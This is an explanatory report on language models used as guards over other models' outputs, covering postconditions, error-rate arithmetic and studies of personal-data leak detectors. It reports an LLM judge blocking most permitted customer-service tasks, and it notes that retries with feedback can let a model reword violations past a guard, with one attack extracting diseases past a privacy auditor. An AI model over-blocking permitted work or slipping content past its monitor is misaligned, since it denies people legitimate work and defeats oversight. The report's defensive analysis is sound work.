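# Language models as runtime guards on other models' outputs

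## What it means for a language model to check a postcondition

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Companies build these models into software that answers customers, summarises records and operates other programs. Many companies add a guard, a component that inspects each output before a person reads it or a program acts on it. The model whose outputs it inspects is called the guarded model. The guard lets through outputs that meet the conditions the operator has set and stops the rest.

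A few lines of code can check some postconditions, such as whether an output is valid JSON, a common format for structured data. No fixed rule can check whether a summary is faithful to its source, or whether a letter reveals something private about the person it describes. For conditions like these, the guard is often a second language model. The second model also makes mistakes, and may make some of them on the same outputs that the first model got wrong.

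### From proofs to contracts

The practice of stating exactly what a program must deliver comes from program verification, the branch of computer science that proves programs correct. Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969), introduced the notation P{Q}R. It means that if the assertion P is true before program Q starts, the assertion R will be true when Q finishes. P is the precondition, and R is what programmers now call the postcondition. Hoare's worked example divides x by y through repeated subtraction. Its postcondition requires that x = r + y × q, where q is the quotient and r the remainder, and that r is smaller than y. A twelve-line proof then covers every pair of non-negative whole numbers on which the program finishes. (With y = 0 it subtracts nothing for ever, and the notation promises nothing about programs that never stop.)

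*Applying "Design by Contract"* (Meyer, 1992) treats these conditions as a contract between a piece of software and its caller. It gives the example of a Paris courier who delivers a parcel within four hours if the client hands over at most 5 kilograms and pays 100 francs. The client must meet the precondition and the courier the postcondition, which makes it clear who is at fault when something goes wrong. In software, a broken postcondition is a bug in the routine that was called.

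Programs written in Meyer's language, Eiffel, can also test their contracts while they run. Meyer saw this mainly as a debugging aid, and developers who trusted a library could leave its postconditions unchecked. A language model's postconditions always need checking, because no proof covers its next output. Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* that the postcondition of a call to a language model holds only where the surrounding program checks it. They examined 496 such calls in 40 popular open-source agent systems and compared the checks in the code with a list of constraints that a separate pipeline had derived without seeing the code. Although 82% of the calls had checks both before and after, only 5.3% met every constraint on the list.

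Meyer let contracts call functions but warned that any such function must be "of unimpeachable quality". He worried that a check might crash or alter what it inspects. When the function is a language model, a more basic worry is that it will return the wrong answer.

### What code can decide

Suppose a customer writes to a shop that her kettle arrived cracked. She would like a replacement, and she needs it before Monday because her daughter starts chemotherapy that day. The shop's assistant, a language model, must turn the message into a record that the courier firm can also read. It produces this:

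`{"summary": "Kettle arrived cracked. Customer wants her money back before Monday, when her daughter starts cancer treatment.", "action": "issue_refund", "amount": 42}`

| Postcondition | What settles it |
|---|---|
| The output parses as JSON and has the three required fields | A parser and a schema |
| The summary has at most 30 words | A word count |
| The action is on the list of permitted tools | A lookup |
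| A refund is at most 50 dollars and follows an approval | A comparison and a search of the log |
| The summary claims nothing that the message does not support | A reading of both texts |
| The summary reveals nothing private | A reading of the summary |

If the log contains an approval, the output passes all four code checks. But it doesn't give the customer the replacement she asked for, and it tells the courier about her daughter's illness, which the courier doesn't need to know. A search for names, phone numbers and addresses would not catch that disclosure. The last two rows are semantic postconditions. They depend on what the text means, so no fixed rule can check them.

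Code can often test part of a semantic condition. *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* (2026), a study of how well language models write formal conditions, calls a postcondition partial if it captures only some of what a program should do. For example, a sorted list must be as long as the original, but a routine that returned the list unsorted would also pass that test. *DATUM* (2026), a system that checks a model's spatial reasoning, uses partial tests like this. Every statement it extracts must quote the exact words it came from, and any number in the statement must appear in that quotation. This stops a number from changing between the reasoning and its formal version, though the paper notes that such checks cover the form of a statement and not its meaning.

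Meyer found that some postconditions in ordinary software cannot be stated formally either. In *Design by Contract*, an interview with Venners (2003), he described a routine that turns a pixel red. The programmer wants a person who is not colour blind to look at the screen and agree that the pixel is red, but no formal language can express that condition. In practice, checking that the colour value falls within a certain range works well enough. Faithfulness and privacy have no comparably simple check, so a model has to read the text.

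A language model doesn't need to check every part of a postcondition. The rule in *MTVA-Bench* (Mishra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) is to "let code enforce everything code can check" and leave the language model judge only what remains. The benchmark grades simulated phone calls after they end, but the same rule applies to live guards. Code checks whether the phone agent called the right tool, with the right values, in the right order. A language model decides whether the caller gave consent or the agent merely assumed it, and whether the agent's spoken claims match what the tools returned.

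Code also constrains the judge. Each verdict must cite a message or tool event that exists, and any claim that the agent broke a rule must quote the agent's instructions word for word. If a reply fails these checks, the judge gets one retry, and the program discards the reply if it fails again. This rules out invented evidence, but the judge can still misread real evidence, as Mishra and colleagues acknowledge. They have not yet compared their judges with blinded human ratings.

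Using a language model for checks that code could do can block many permitted actions. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) measured this on customer-service tasks with written procedures. Without a guard, the agent completed 91% of the tasks that the procedures permitted and held back on only 32% of those they forbade. When a second language model judged every action, the agent held back on 98% of the forbidden tasks but completed only 24% of the permitted ones. With rules compiled into code, it also held back on 98% of the forbidden tasks, and it completed 90% of the permitted ones. The tests used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, and a better judge might well block less. Two of the three authors also work at the company whose software the rule checker was developed from. It is hard to attribute the 66-point gap in completion to either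 of these facts.

The rules fail where the table above suggests they would. On R-Judge, a set of 571 records of agent behaviour, Xiao and colleagues found 87.0% of the unsafe records with code alone. The records they missed were unsafe because of what the text meant.

### Judge, classifier and probe

The most flexible guard is an LLM judge, a general language model prompted to decide whether an output meets a stated condition. An operator can change the condition by rewriting the prompt. The judge needs every text that the answer depends on. To assess faithfulness, it needs the customer's message as well as the summary, while for privacy the summary may be enough. It returns a verdict, often just YES or NO, sometimes a grade or a reason.

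A trained classifier is narrower than a judge because developers fine-tune it on examples labeled for one kind of violation. It returns either a score for the text, usually between 0 and 1, or a label for each word. It tends to be smaller than a judge and take less compute to run, but detecting a new kind of violation requires new examples and more training.

A probe does not read the text at all. While a language model processes text it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, and a probe is a small classifier that takes those numbers as its input. In the simplest version it multiplies the activations h by learned weights w, adds a constant b, and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1:

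s = σ(w · h + b)

*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes SAFE, a small add-on that reads the internal features of a robot's control model and keeps a running failure score. Monitors like this can detect a failure before it is visible in the scene, but developers must refit them for every new control model. A monitor that watches the robot from outside carries over from one model to the next. The same trade-off should hold for text, since a probe fitted on one model's activations doesn't work on another's.

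To turn a guard's score into a decision, the operator picks a threshold, and the guard stops every output that scores at or above it. Lowering the threshold catches more violations but also stops more acceptable outputs. SAFE sets its threshold using successful runs, which limits the rate of false alarms but does not establish how many failures the guard misses. A judge that answers only YES or NO also has a threshold, but it is implicit in the wording of the prompt, so operators cannot adjust it by a known amount. They can get a usable score by asking for a grade, averaging several answers, or taking the probability that the model assigns to the word "yes".

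### Counting the errors

Take 100,000 outputs, of which 1% are violations. The guard misses 5% of the violations and stops 1% of the acceptable outputs.

| | Guard stops it | Guard lets it pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Acceptable output | 990 | 98,010 | 99,000 |
| Total | 1,940 | 98,060 | 100,000 |

The miss rate is the share of violations that pass, here 50 in 1,000, or 5%. Recall is the share of violations that the guard catches, 95%. The false alarm rate is the share of acceptable outputs that the guard stops, 990 in 99,000, or 1%. Precision is the share of alarms that are real, 950 in 1,940, or 49%. About half of the guard's alarms are false, even though it stops only 1% of acceptable outputs, because acceptable outputs are far more common than violations.

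With v for the share of outputs that are violations, m for the miss rate and f for the false alarm rate:

precision = v(1 − m) / [v(1 − m) + (1 − v)f]

The same guard's precision would climb to 91% if violations rose to 10% of outputs, and drop to 9% if they fell to 0.1%. Precision on a test set is therefore a poor guide to precision in traffic with a different violation rate. The rules that Xiao and colleagues ran on R-Judge had a precision of 97.0%, but more than half of those records were unsafe. Their figures imply a false alarm rate of about 3%. In traffic with 1% violations, the same rules would have a precision of roughly 23%.

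Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is misleading here because a guard that let everything through would score 99%, higher than the 98.96% scored by the guard in the table.

The remaining measure, AUROC, describes the guard's scores before anyone chooses a threshold. It is the chance that the guard gives a randomly drawn violation a higher score than a randomly drawn acceptable output, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AUROC allows a fair comparison of two scoring guards, but it does not determine the miss rate at the threshold in use. The error rates in the table do not determine AUROC either, since they are compatible with any value from about 0.94 to above 0.999.

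### After the guard says no

Meyer allowed a routine two responses to a failed contract. It can try again, or it can give up and report the failure to its caller, which he called "organized panic". Guards on language models have similar options. They can block the output and either refuse the user or refer the case to a person. They can redact it if they can locate the offending words and the rest is usable without them. For example, deleting the clause about the daughter's treatment fixes the privacy breach in the kettle record, but no deletion can change a refund into a replacement. They can also send the output back for another try, usually with an explanation. In Xiao and colleagues' system, the model receives the name of the broken rule, a short reason and any step it should take first.

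Retrying is harmless when the check is exact. In Meyer's example, a program asks a user up to five times for a whole number, and any input it accepts is certain to be one. If a guard misses some errors, an answer it accepts may still be wrong. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, calls the result of such a loop a survivor, and the wrong answers that survive are the ones the verifier failed to detect.

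Some arithmetic shows how much this can matter. Suppose that on one awkward request nine drafts in ten are violations, and the guard has the error rates from the table. If it blocks after a single draft, a violation gets out 4.5% of the time. If it keeps asking until a draft passes, and the drafts are independent, the share is

vm / [vm + (1 − v)(1 − f)] = 0.045 / 0.144

or 31%. A few retries do far less damage. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) derives a bound for a closely related procedure, in which a system draws several candidates and submits a random one from those the verifier accepts. Wrong acceptances cost at most the number of candidates multiplied by the verifier's average miss rate, so small budgets behave almost as if the verifier were perfect, while large ones run into a ceiling.

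Feedback may strengthen the selection. A model given the guard's reason for rejecting a passage can either remove the violation or reword it in a way the guard misses, and the guard accepts both results. This effect of feedback is an inference, not an experimental finding. Han supports the survivor effect with proofs and simulated data but does not test feedback on a live guard.

*Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) provides a good counter-example, in which the retry adds new information. Its system flags doubtful claims about molecules, then gives the model the correct reference value and has it rewrite them. The verifier flagged 82% of the wrong claims, the model corrected 97% of those, and the error rate fell from 22% to about 4%. Nearly nine-tenths of the remaining errors were ones the verifier had not flagged.

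### Whose violations?

A guard's miss rate depends on the violations used to measure it. Developers often use examples that people wrote or other models produced, because those are easy to get, but an operator needs to know the miss rate on violations that the guarded model itself produces. Han points out that verifiers in general can be excellent on random errors and still accept the errors that their own generators tend to make. The danger is greatest when the guard and the guarded model err on the same items, and a model that checks its own output is an extreme case.

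An average miss rate can hide differences between kinds of violation. A miss rate of 5% might mean that every violation has a one-in-twenty chance of slipping through, or that one kind, making up a twentieth of the total, always slips through while the guard catches all the others. In the second case, replacing the guarded model with one whose violations are more often of that kind raises the miss rate, even though the guard hasn't changed.

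Measuring the right number is tedious because people have to label outputs from the guarded model, including those the guard let pass. In the example above, a random sample of 2,000 passed outputs would contain about one violation.

### A judge that errs in one direction

Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, avoided the labelling by constructing the answers. The test set holds 210 short answers to 15 science questions, each with a checklist of ten claims that a complete answer would contain. Each answer includes a random selection of these claims, often with decoy sentences on the same subject in place of the missing ones, so the correct verdict on every checklist line is known in advance. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, then judged line by line whether the answer contained the claim.

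On the 180 answers for which the judge returned usable verdicts, it was wrong on 4.72% of lines. It marked 10.4% of the absent elements as present, but only 0.1% of the present ones as absent. These are its miss rate and false alarm rate, respectively, if a missing element counts as the violation. One answer about refrigerators never mentions a valve, yet the judge ticked the line about refrigerant passing through an expansion valve, even though it had correctly rejected a decoy in the same answer.

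A gate built on these verdicts will pass too many answers. The judge credited each answer with 0.46 elements too many on average, so answers just short of the pass mark tend to pass, while answers that deserve to pass almost never fail. With a pass mark of five out of ten, the gate agreed with the true result on 92.8% of answers; at seven, it agreed on 91.7%. Raising the pass mark would offset the average overcount but would not fully solve the problem, because the errors are unevenly spread. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of the 85 errors. Each line came up in about 14 answers, so the judge was wrong on roughly a third of its verdicts on those five lines and on under 4% elsewhere. If one of the five is the most important requirement, a higher pass mark does little to ensure that passing answers meet it. It would be better to rewrite those lines or find a way to check them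 with code.

A live gate must also handle the 30 answers without usable verdicts. If it treats an unreadable verdict as a rejection, its accuracy at a pass mark of five falls from 92.8% to 85.2% over all 210 answers. Zhu tested only one judge, on a task close to spotting known sentences, so a realistic checklist would probably produce more errors.

An operator might not notice the judge's errors, because people complain when a guard wrongly stops their work, and this judge almost never does that. The usual reliability statistics that don't require correct answers for comparison wouldn't help either. Zhu computed one of them, a standard measure of how consistent the items on a test are with each other, and got 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for error-free verdicts.

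## "No personal data": rules, classifiers and an LLM judge tested on the same leaks

The postcondition "the output contains no personal data" covers email addresses, which have a recognisable form, and jobs and illnesses, which don't. Code might handle email addresses but be useless for jobs and illnesses. In *Safer Reasoning Traces*, Ahrend, Eder and colleagues (2026) ran several kinds of guard on the same leaks and counted what each caught for each type of data.

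### Getting six models to leak

The team, at the Technical University of Munich, took invented personal data of 11 types from a public dataset. The types were name, sex, job title, company name, date of birth, phone number, email address, credit card number, US social security number, IP address (which locates a device on the internet) and MAC address (which identifies its network hardware). In each trial, the team put one item in the prompt, in a sentence such as "my email is ...", and then asked the model for it. Under the policy, the assistant should not restate personal data.

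The guarded models were Anthropic's Claude Opus, OpenAI's o3 and four models with downloadable weights: Llama 3.3, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 and Mixtral. All date from 2025 or earlier. For each data type, every model had 100 trials with a plain question and 100 with a prompt that also asked it to write out its reasoning. A reply counted as a leak if it repeated the whole item anywhere, including in the reasoning, regardless of case or spacing.

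On average, the models leaked the item in 52.3% of plain trials and 86.3% of trials with reasoning. Llama 3.3 leaked the email address once in 100 plain trials and in every trial with reasoning. The rate for o3, the model that leaked the least, rose from 16.8% to 63.7%.

Reasoning may not explain the whole rise, because the prompts also differed in what they asked for. One plain prompt asked the model to list any email addresses relevant to the study, while the reasoning prompt asked directly for the item and required a final answer. A smaller experiment that varied how much the models could reason suggests that reasoning does contribute. Qwen3 leaked in 46% of trials with reasoning switched off and in 93% with an allowance of 138 tokens (word fragments). Larger allowances did not raise the rate further.

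The prompts printed in the appendix also contain no instruction to keep the item secret. If the models never received one, the leak rates mostly measure how readily a model answers a question about something the user has just told it. This would weaken the study as a test of whether models follow instructions, but much less as a test of guards. The study still tested the guards on thousands of leaks that the guarded models had produced themselves, which is the kind of test set an operator needs.

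### What each guard caught

The rules detect email addresses by an @, phone numbers by a plus sign, MAC addresses by colons, social security numbers by hyphens, and credit card numbers by a run of 12 to 19 digits. They have no pattern for names, sex, jobs or companies.

The second guard is a word-frequency classifier. It counts words and word pairs, gives rare ones more weight, and feeds the weighted counts into a simple statistical model. The researchers trained it on 2,220 texts, half containing personal data and half with the data removed.

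GLiNER2 is an entity recogniser, a model that marks where a text names a person, a place or another type of thing. It looks for whichever types the user lists. The model is small by current standards, with 205 million parameters, and the team used it without further training.

The LLM judge was o4-mini, a small OpenAI model. Its prompt named the data type to look for and asked for a verdict, a confidence score and a replacement message. The team also tried Claude Opus as a judge, with a longer prompt.

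All the guards worked on the replies with reasoning. Adding up the counts for the six guarded models gives these recalls, in percent:

| Data type | Leaks | Rules | Word-frequency classifier | GLiNER2 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 584 | 0 | 1 | 100 | 26 |
| Sex | 599 | 0 | 99 | 100 | 50 |
| Job title | 597 | 0 | 28 | 100 | 6 |
| Company | 579 | 0 | 20 | 99 | 28 |
| Date of birth | 528 | 37 | 34 | 100 | 52 |
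| IP address | 553 | 53 | 11 | 90 | 46 |
| MAC address | 559 | 100 | 40 | 82 | 59 |
| Phone number | 493 | 52 | 7 | 99 | 68 |
| Email address | 544 | 100 | 84 | 100 | 73 |
| Credit card | 251 | 100 | 3 | 100 | 85 |
| Social security number | 410 | 32 | 20 | 100 | 81 |
| All types | 5,697 | 39 | 34 | 97 | 49 |

(For sex, o4-mini's figure rests on 552 leaks, because its results list only 53 of DeepSeek-R1's 100.)

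On DeepSeek-R1's replies, the rules caught all 89 leaked email addresses and all 92 MAC addresses, but none of the 100 names or 100 job titles. The results split the same way for the other five guarded models. The rules almost never stopped a clean reply. They caught about half of the phone numbers, presumably those written with a plus sign, and a third of the social security numbers, presumably those with hyphens. These partial failures seem to come from crude patterns, and a programmer could fix much of that in an afternoon, but better patterns would still not find job titles.

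The classifier caught 99% of leaks of a person's sex but 3% of leaked card numbers, as we would expect if it had learned to recognize particular words. "Male" and "female" recur across leaks, while every card number is new.

The judge did best on cards and social security numbers and worst on job titles, where it caught 38 of 597. Its prompt did not define a leak. A model could reasonably conclude that "accountant", with no name attached, identifies nobody, though the experiment cannot show whether o4-mini reasoned this way. Guards differ in what they treat as a disclosure. *PrivacyEvalClaw* (Nakka, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared automatic and human verdicts on whether replies to manipulative prompts disclosed personal data. The best LLM judge matched the human verdicts 80% of the time, and the majority vote of 12 guard models matched them 51% of the time.

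### The recogniser that stopped everything

GLiNER2 caught the largest share of leaks, 97%, but it also blocked all 504 clean replies from five of the guarded models, so for those five it stopped nearly everything. Ahrend and colleagues' summary gives it an average recall of 0.560, while their detailed results give 0.90 to 0.99. The two sets of figures agree to the third decimal place if the summary's "recall" averages the share of leaks caught with the share of clean replies let through.

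On o3 it did tell leaks from clean replies. It caught 95% of the leaks and stopped 45 of 399 clean replies, a false alarm rate of 11%. That rate would still be too high for most uses, because if 1% of replies leaked personal data, only about 8% of its alarms would be real.

The main score in the study hides this. For each data type, the researchers computed F1, which combines recall and precision:

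F1 = 2 × leaks caught / (2 × leaks caught + leaks missed + false alarms)

They then took a weighted average over the types, with a weight of 1 for names, sex, jobs and companies; 3 for dates of birth, phone numbers, email addresses and network identifiers; and 9 for credit cards and social security numbers. The last column of the table below was added for this report. It gives the score, calculated from the leak counts, of a hypothetical guard that blocks every reply.

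| Guarded model | Rules | Classifier | GLiNER2 | o4-mini | Claude Opus as judge | Block everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.637 | 0.118 | 0.619 | 0.393 | 0.256 | 0.628 |
| Claude Opus | 0.421 | 0.377 | 0.668 | 0.490 | 0.566 | 0.671 |
| o3 | 0.674 | 0.442 | 0.933 | 0.876 | 0.666 | 0.565 |
| Qwen3 | 0.696 | 0.163 | 0.882 | 0.652 | 0.964 | 0.889 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.671 | 0.261 | 0.982 | 0.923 | 0.998 | 0.988 |
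| Mixtral | 0.694 | 0.500 | 0.962 | 0.761 | 0.995 | 0.995 |

Blocking every reply scores higher than GLiNER2 on five of the six models, and higher than every guard on Claude Opus. It does well because 86% of the replies were leaks, so it blocks few clean ones by mistake. It scores clearly below the better guards only on o3, which produced the most clean replies.

Ahrend and colleagues conclude that no guard is best for every model, and their scores support this. The Opus judge leads on three models, GLiNER2 on two and the rules on one. But some of these leads depend on very few leaks. DeepSeek-R1 leaked a credit card number in one of 100 trials. The rules caught it without a false alarm, so they scored 1 on credit cards, a type with the highest weight. GLiNER2 also caught it but stopped all 99 clean replies too, and scored 0.02. Without credit cards, the rules' overall score on this model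 falls to 0.52 and GLiNER2's rises to 0.81.

The researchers suggest that DeepSeek-R1's long reasoning puts personal data in transformed contexts that guards fail to recognise. This is hard to reconcile with their own definition, under which every leak was a word-for-word copy. On DeepSeek-R1's outputs, the Opus judge missed all 100 IP addresses, all 92 MAC addresses and all 50 social security numbers. It also missed all 24 social security numbers that o3 leaked, while the weaker o4-mini caught 23 of them. The study offers no convincing explanation for these failures, and an operator could not have predicted them from the judge's results on Llama 3.3, where it missed four of 1,090 leaks.

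GLiNER2's false alarms might be partly due to the threshold, which the team fixed at 0.4. In *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, Hsu and Berlin (2026) instead set thresholds so that, for each data type, a detector wrongly flagged at most 0.1% of 100,000 real chatbot conversations. Under that limit, a version of GLiNER2 adapted to personal data found 98% of the texts with email addresses in one benchmark, but only 57% of those with credit card numbers. In a second benchmark, it found 97.5% of the texts with credit card numbers. These figures are more useful to an operator than recall measured with no limit on false alarms, although the gap between the benchmarks shows how much they depend on the test texts.

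### A guard that repeats what it checks

While developing the judge, Ahrend and colleagues found that it tended to repeat its instructions and write long replies, which could expose the data again. They therefore wrote a short prompt that forbids quoting or explaining and requires a fixed output format. When o4-mini finds a leak, it returns a stock notice that the reply has been redacted.

The prompt for the Opus judge also forbids repetition, but its example of a clean verdict puts the entire checked reply into the field for redacted text. If the judge follows the example, every leak it misses appears again in its output and in any log that keeps that output. A guard that only has to decide whether to stop a reply doesn't need to return the text, because the program that calls it already has a copy.

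A judge that runs on another company's servers also exposes the text to that company, even if it outputs only YES or NO. *SurrogateShield* (2026) notes that using cloud services to detect personal data means sending out the text the operator wants to protect. Of the models in the Munich experiment, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 and Mixtral can run on an operator's own machines, but o4-mini cannot. An operator who used o4-mini as the judge would send every reply to OpenAI to find out whether it was safe to release. The rules and GLiNER2 can also run locally.

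### Initials, masks and illnesses

The Munich experiment counted only verbatim copies as leaks, so it cannot show how the guards handle "the card ending in 7828" or "she turned 40 last spring". The scoring would have treated blocking such a reply as a false alarm. The team looked for partial copies and found that the models always returned the whole item in their setting. That is unsurprising when the prompt asks for the item directly, and it provides little evidence about what models reveal in summaries or letters.

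*REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that separates these cases. It contains 13,427 invented records in 25 languages, with labels for 51 types of personal data. Each label also records how sensitive the item is and whether it appears in full ("John Smith"), in part ("J. Smith", or the last four digits of a number) or in obfuscated form. The researchers ran their detectors on 1,000 of the records.

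One detector was Presidio, a widely used open-source tool from Microsoft that combines patterns with a small entity recogniser for names and places. Two others were general language models, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a prompt asking them to extract personal data. (OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a small model trained for the task, came between Presidio and the language models overall.)

| Recall | Presidio | GPT-4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
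|---|---|---|---|
| High-sensitivity items | 0.07 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Partial mentions | 0.02 | 0.78 | 0.84 |

The high-sensitivity group includes religion, sexual orientation, political party, union membership, ethnicity, criminal offences, medical information and dates of birth. Presidio did worst on this group, where a disclosure can do the most harm. Its recall on low-sensitivity items, such as cities and job titles, was 0.23. The language models did better on high-sensitivity items than on the rest.

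Presidio's 0.07 is probably due more to missing categories than to misread text. It is built to find names and numbers and has no way to recognise a religion. Even for complete mentions, its recall was only 0.23, across 25 languages and many types it was never set up to find. An operator who configured it for one language and a few types would get much better figures, but would still have to write a detector for "diagnosed with asthma".

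The language models missed roughly a quarter of the high-sensitivity items, a poor result if a guard has to stop them. Some of those misses may not matter for a guard, because an item also counted as missed if the detector found it but named the wrong type. But the miss rate could be higher on real data, because the invented records may be too easy. Vats and colleagues point out that religion and health often appear in them as distinctive words. The sensitivity labels are also the least reliable part of the benchmark. Two human annotators agreed on 90.5% of them, but that was only modestly better than chance because most items fall into the same few groups.

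Presidio's recall on obfuscated mentions was 0.07, and the language models also did worse on these than on partial mentions. These results matter less than they seem to, because the category includes masks such as "[NAME]" and "REDACTED", which a guard can correctly let through. It also includes text distorted by scanning errors, which may still identify someone.

Text can also leak personal information without containing any single phrase that a detector could flag. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) describes an attack on a system that summarises groups of user chats and has a language model audit the summaries for privacy. The auditors found almost no violations, although the attackers could confidently extract a user's disease from 163 summaries.

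### Where patterns did better

Zafar and Nowaczyk compared Presidio with a language model on text that people might type in a hurry. Zafar and Nowaczyk (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, wrote templates for 100 tidy examples and 560 messy ones, with missing punctuation, abbreviations, typos or two languages in one sentence, and filled them with invented data. The language model was Qwen2.5-3B, small enough for a company to run itself. Recall in percent, on tidy and then on messy text, was:

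| Data type | Presidio | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Social security number | 100, 100 | 100, 92 |
| IP address | 100, 100 | 100, 86 |
| Credit card | 90, 70 | 100, 54 |
| Email address | 100, 95 | 100, 94 |
| Phone number | 80, 76 | 100, 100 |
| Name | 97, 95 | 73, 78 |

Presidio's patterns found every social security number and IP address, however chaotic the surrounding words, because pattern matching doesn't depend on those words. The language model read the whole text and sometimes missed the number. On 14 of the 560 messy examples, it also produced output that the program could not parse, so those checks returned no result.

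The patterns missed items written in formats they didn't cover, such as "eugenewalker at example dot com" and phone numbers with an extension. Presidio found every date of birth, but only by treating almost anything numeric as a date, and on messy text about half of its date-of-birth alarms were false.

The language model's low score on credit cards overstates the risk of using it as a guard, because many of the misses were card numbers that it had labelled as social security numbers. A guard that blocks both would still have stopped them. A stronger model might also close the gap on the other types. Qwen2.5-3B is far weaker than the models in REDACT, and Zafar and Nowaczyk call for tests with larger models. Their result is still a good reason not to replace a working pattern with a small language model.

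Oddly, patterns found 100% of social security numbers here but only 32% in Munich. Presidio's patterns are more careful than a search for hyphens, but the test data probably differed as well. Zafar and Nowaczyk's generator seems to have written every number in the standard hyphenated form. Perfect recall on such data shows that the pattern fits that format, but not that it would find numbers as customers write them.

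### Which parts need a model

If the operator already knows the value to protect, code can search for it. The Munich researchers detected leaks by searching the reply for the item from the prompt, so the same search, run before release, would have caught every leak in their experiment without any of the five guards. Many real systems could run this search because they have a customer's name, address and account number on file.

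In *Redacting Personal Data*, Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested removing personal data from 100 short, invented résumés before the text reached a language model. Code searched for the applicant's name, which the system already had, and patterns covered phone numbers, addresses and the like. Together they caught 800 of 900 items. The 100 misses were all referees' names, one on each résumé, which the system lacked. Adding a small entity recogniser caught those too and took about 13 milliseconds per résumé. The résumés followed one layout and drew on only five referees' names, so real documents would produce some misses. Still, it seems right to use exact search for known values, patterns for identifiers with a fixed form, and a small model for names the system doesn't have.

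Identifiers without a distinctive form fall in between. Hsu and Berlin give the example "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!", which one public dataset labels as containing a passport number, although nothing in the sentence mentions a passport. Their own detector's recall on social security numbers was 24% by the original labels, and 92% on the same outputs after they relabelled the data to require some supporting context. Before choosing a guard for such cases, an operator has to decide whether a bare number counts as a violation. If it does, a broad pattern will find it but will also stop many order numbers. If it doesn't, the guard has to take context into account, though a small trained model may be enough.

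A general language model is worth using to detect facts about a person's health, beliefs or private life, because they can be worded in any way. In the kettle record from the previous section, it would have a fair chance of noticing the daughter's cancer treatment. But whether to block the record depends on who will receive it, since it might be acceptable for the shop's own staff but not for the courier. None of these experiments told the guard who would receive the text, so they did not test that judgement.

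## OpenAI's Privacy Filter: a small model trained to mark personal data

In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a small language model that marks personal data in a text so that other software can mask it or block the text. It is a trained classifier that labels every word. Anyone can download it and run it on a laptop, so an operator can check outputs without sending them to another company. In the REDACT tests, it found more personal data than Presidio's patterns did and less than the large language models did.

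Published figures for the filter's recall vary widely. OpenAI's main result is 98%, while an outside test on financial documents measured 49%. The gap comes partly from different scoring methods, partly from disagreement about what counts as personal data, and partly from personal data that the filter does miss.

### From predicting text to labelling it

OpenAI (2026) started from an ordinary generative model, similar to its open-weight gpt-oss models but smaller. Such a model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. OpenAI's engineers replaced the output layer so that the model instead assigns probabilities to 33 labels for each token already in the text. They also let the model use the 128 tokens on either side of each token to label it, whereas a generative model can use only the tokens that come before. Then they trained the model on texts in which personal data was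 labelled.

The filter has 1.5 billion parameters but uses only 50 million for each token. It labels the whole text in a single pass, which makes it much faster than a judge model that writes out an answer.

Privacy Filter's eight categories are private persons' names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web or IP addresses, and dates, plus account numbers and secrets such as passwords. Each category has four labels, for a token that begins a marked passage (B), lies inside it (I), ends it (E) or is the whole passage (S, for single). One more label, O, marks background text, which brings the total to 8 × 4 + 1 = 33 labels.

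The model card, OpenAI's technical description of the filter, contains the sentence "Ben Morgan lives at 12 3rd St." If each word were one token, the correct labels would be:

| Ben | Morgan | lives | at | 12 | 3rd | St. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-person | E-person | O | O | B-address | I-address | E-address |

The masking software then replaces each marked passage, which leaves "[PRIVATE_PERSON] lives at [PRIVATE_ADDRESS]".

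The labels have to fit together. A B must lead to an I or an E of the same category, and an E cannot follow background text. If the software simply took the most probable label for each token, it could produce a sequence that breaks these rules. Suppose the model gave the last three words these probabilities (the numbers are invented, and the other categories are left out):

| | O | B-address | I-address | E-address | S-address |
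|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.30 | **0.60** | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 3rd | **0.45** | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| St. | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.02 | **0.85** | 0.02 |

The most probable labels for the three words are B, O, E, which would mark the middle of an address as background. The filter's decoder, the step that turns probabilities into final labels, picks the best sequence that obeys the rules. Here that is B, I, E, with a product of 0.60 × 0.40 × 0.85 = 0.204. The next best is O, O, O, with 0.0135. The decoder therefore marks the whole address, including the middle word, even though that word's most probable label was O.

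In general, the decoder looks for the permitted sequence of labels y with the highest total

score(y) = Σ [log p(yᵢ) + b(yᵢ₋₁, yᵢ)]

where p(yᵢ) is the model's probability for the label of token i, and b is an adjustment for moving from one label to the next. (The filter also scores how a sequence starts and ends.) A ten-token sentence has about 1.5 quadrillion possible label sequences, so the decoder can't try them all. It uses the Viterbi algorithm, which moves through the sentence and keeps, for each label, only the best sequence so far that ends in that label. For ten tokens this takes fewer than 10,000 comparisons.

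Operators tune the filter by changing the adjustments b. If the model gives "Rose" a probability of 0.70 of being background and 0.30 of being a one-word name, the decoder leaves it unmarked. Raising the adjustment for starting a passage by log 3 triples the name's score to 0.90, which exceeds 0.70, so the decoder marks the word. It will also mark "rose" the flower wherever the model gives it the same probabilities. The adjustment works like a threshold, and it does little to catch personal data when the model gives the correct label almost no probability.

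### The benchmark and its correction

OpenAI's main results come from PII-Masking-300k, a public collection of invented texts in six languages. The first three scores in the table are based on individual tokens, and the last is based on whole passages.

| | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 by passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
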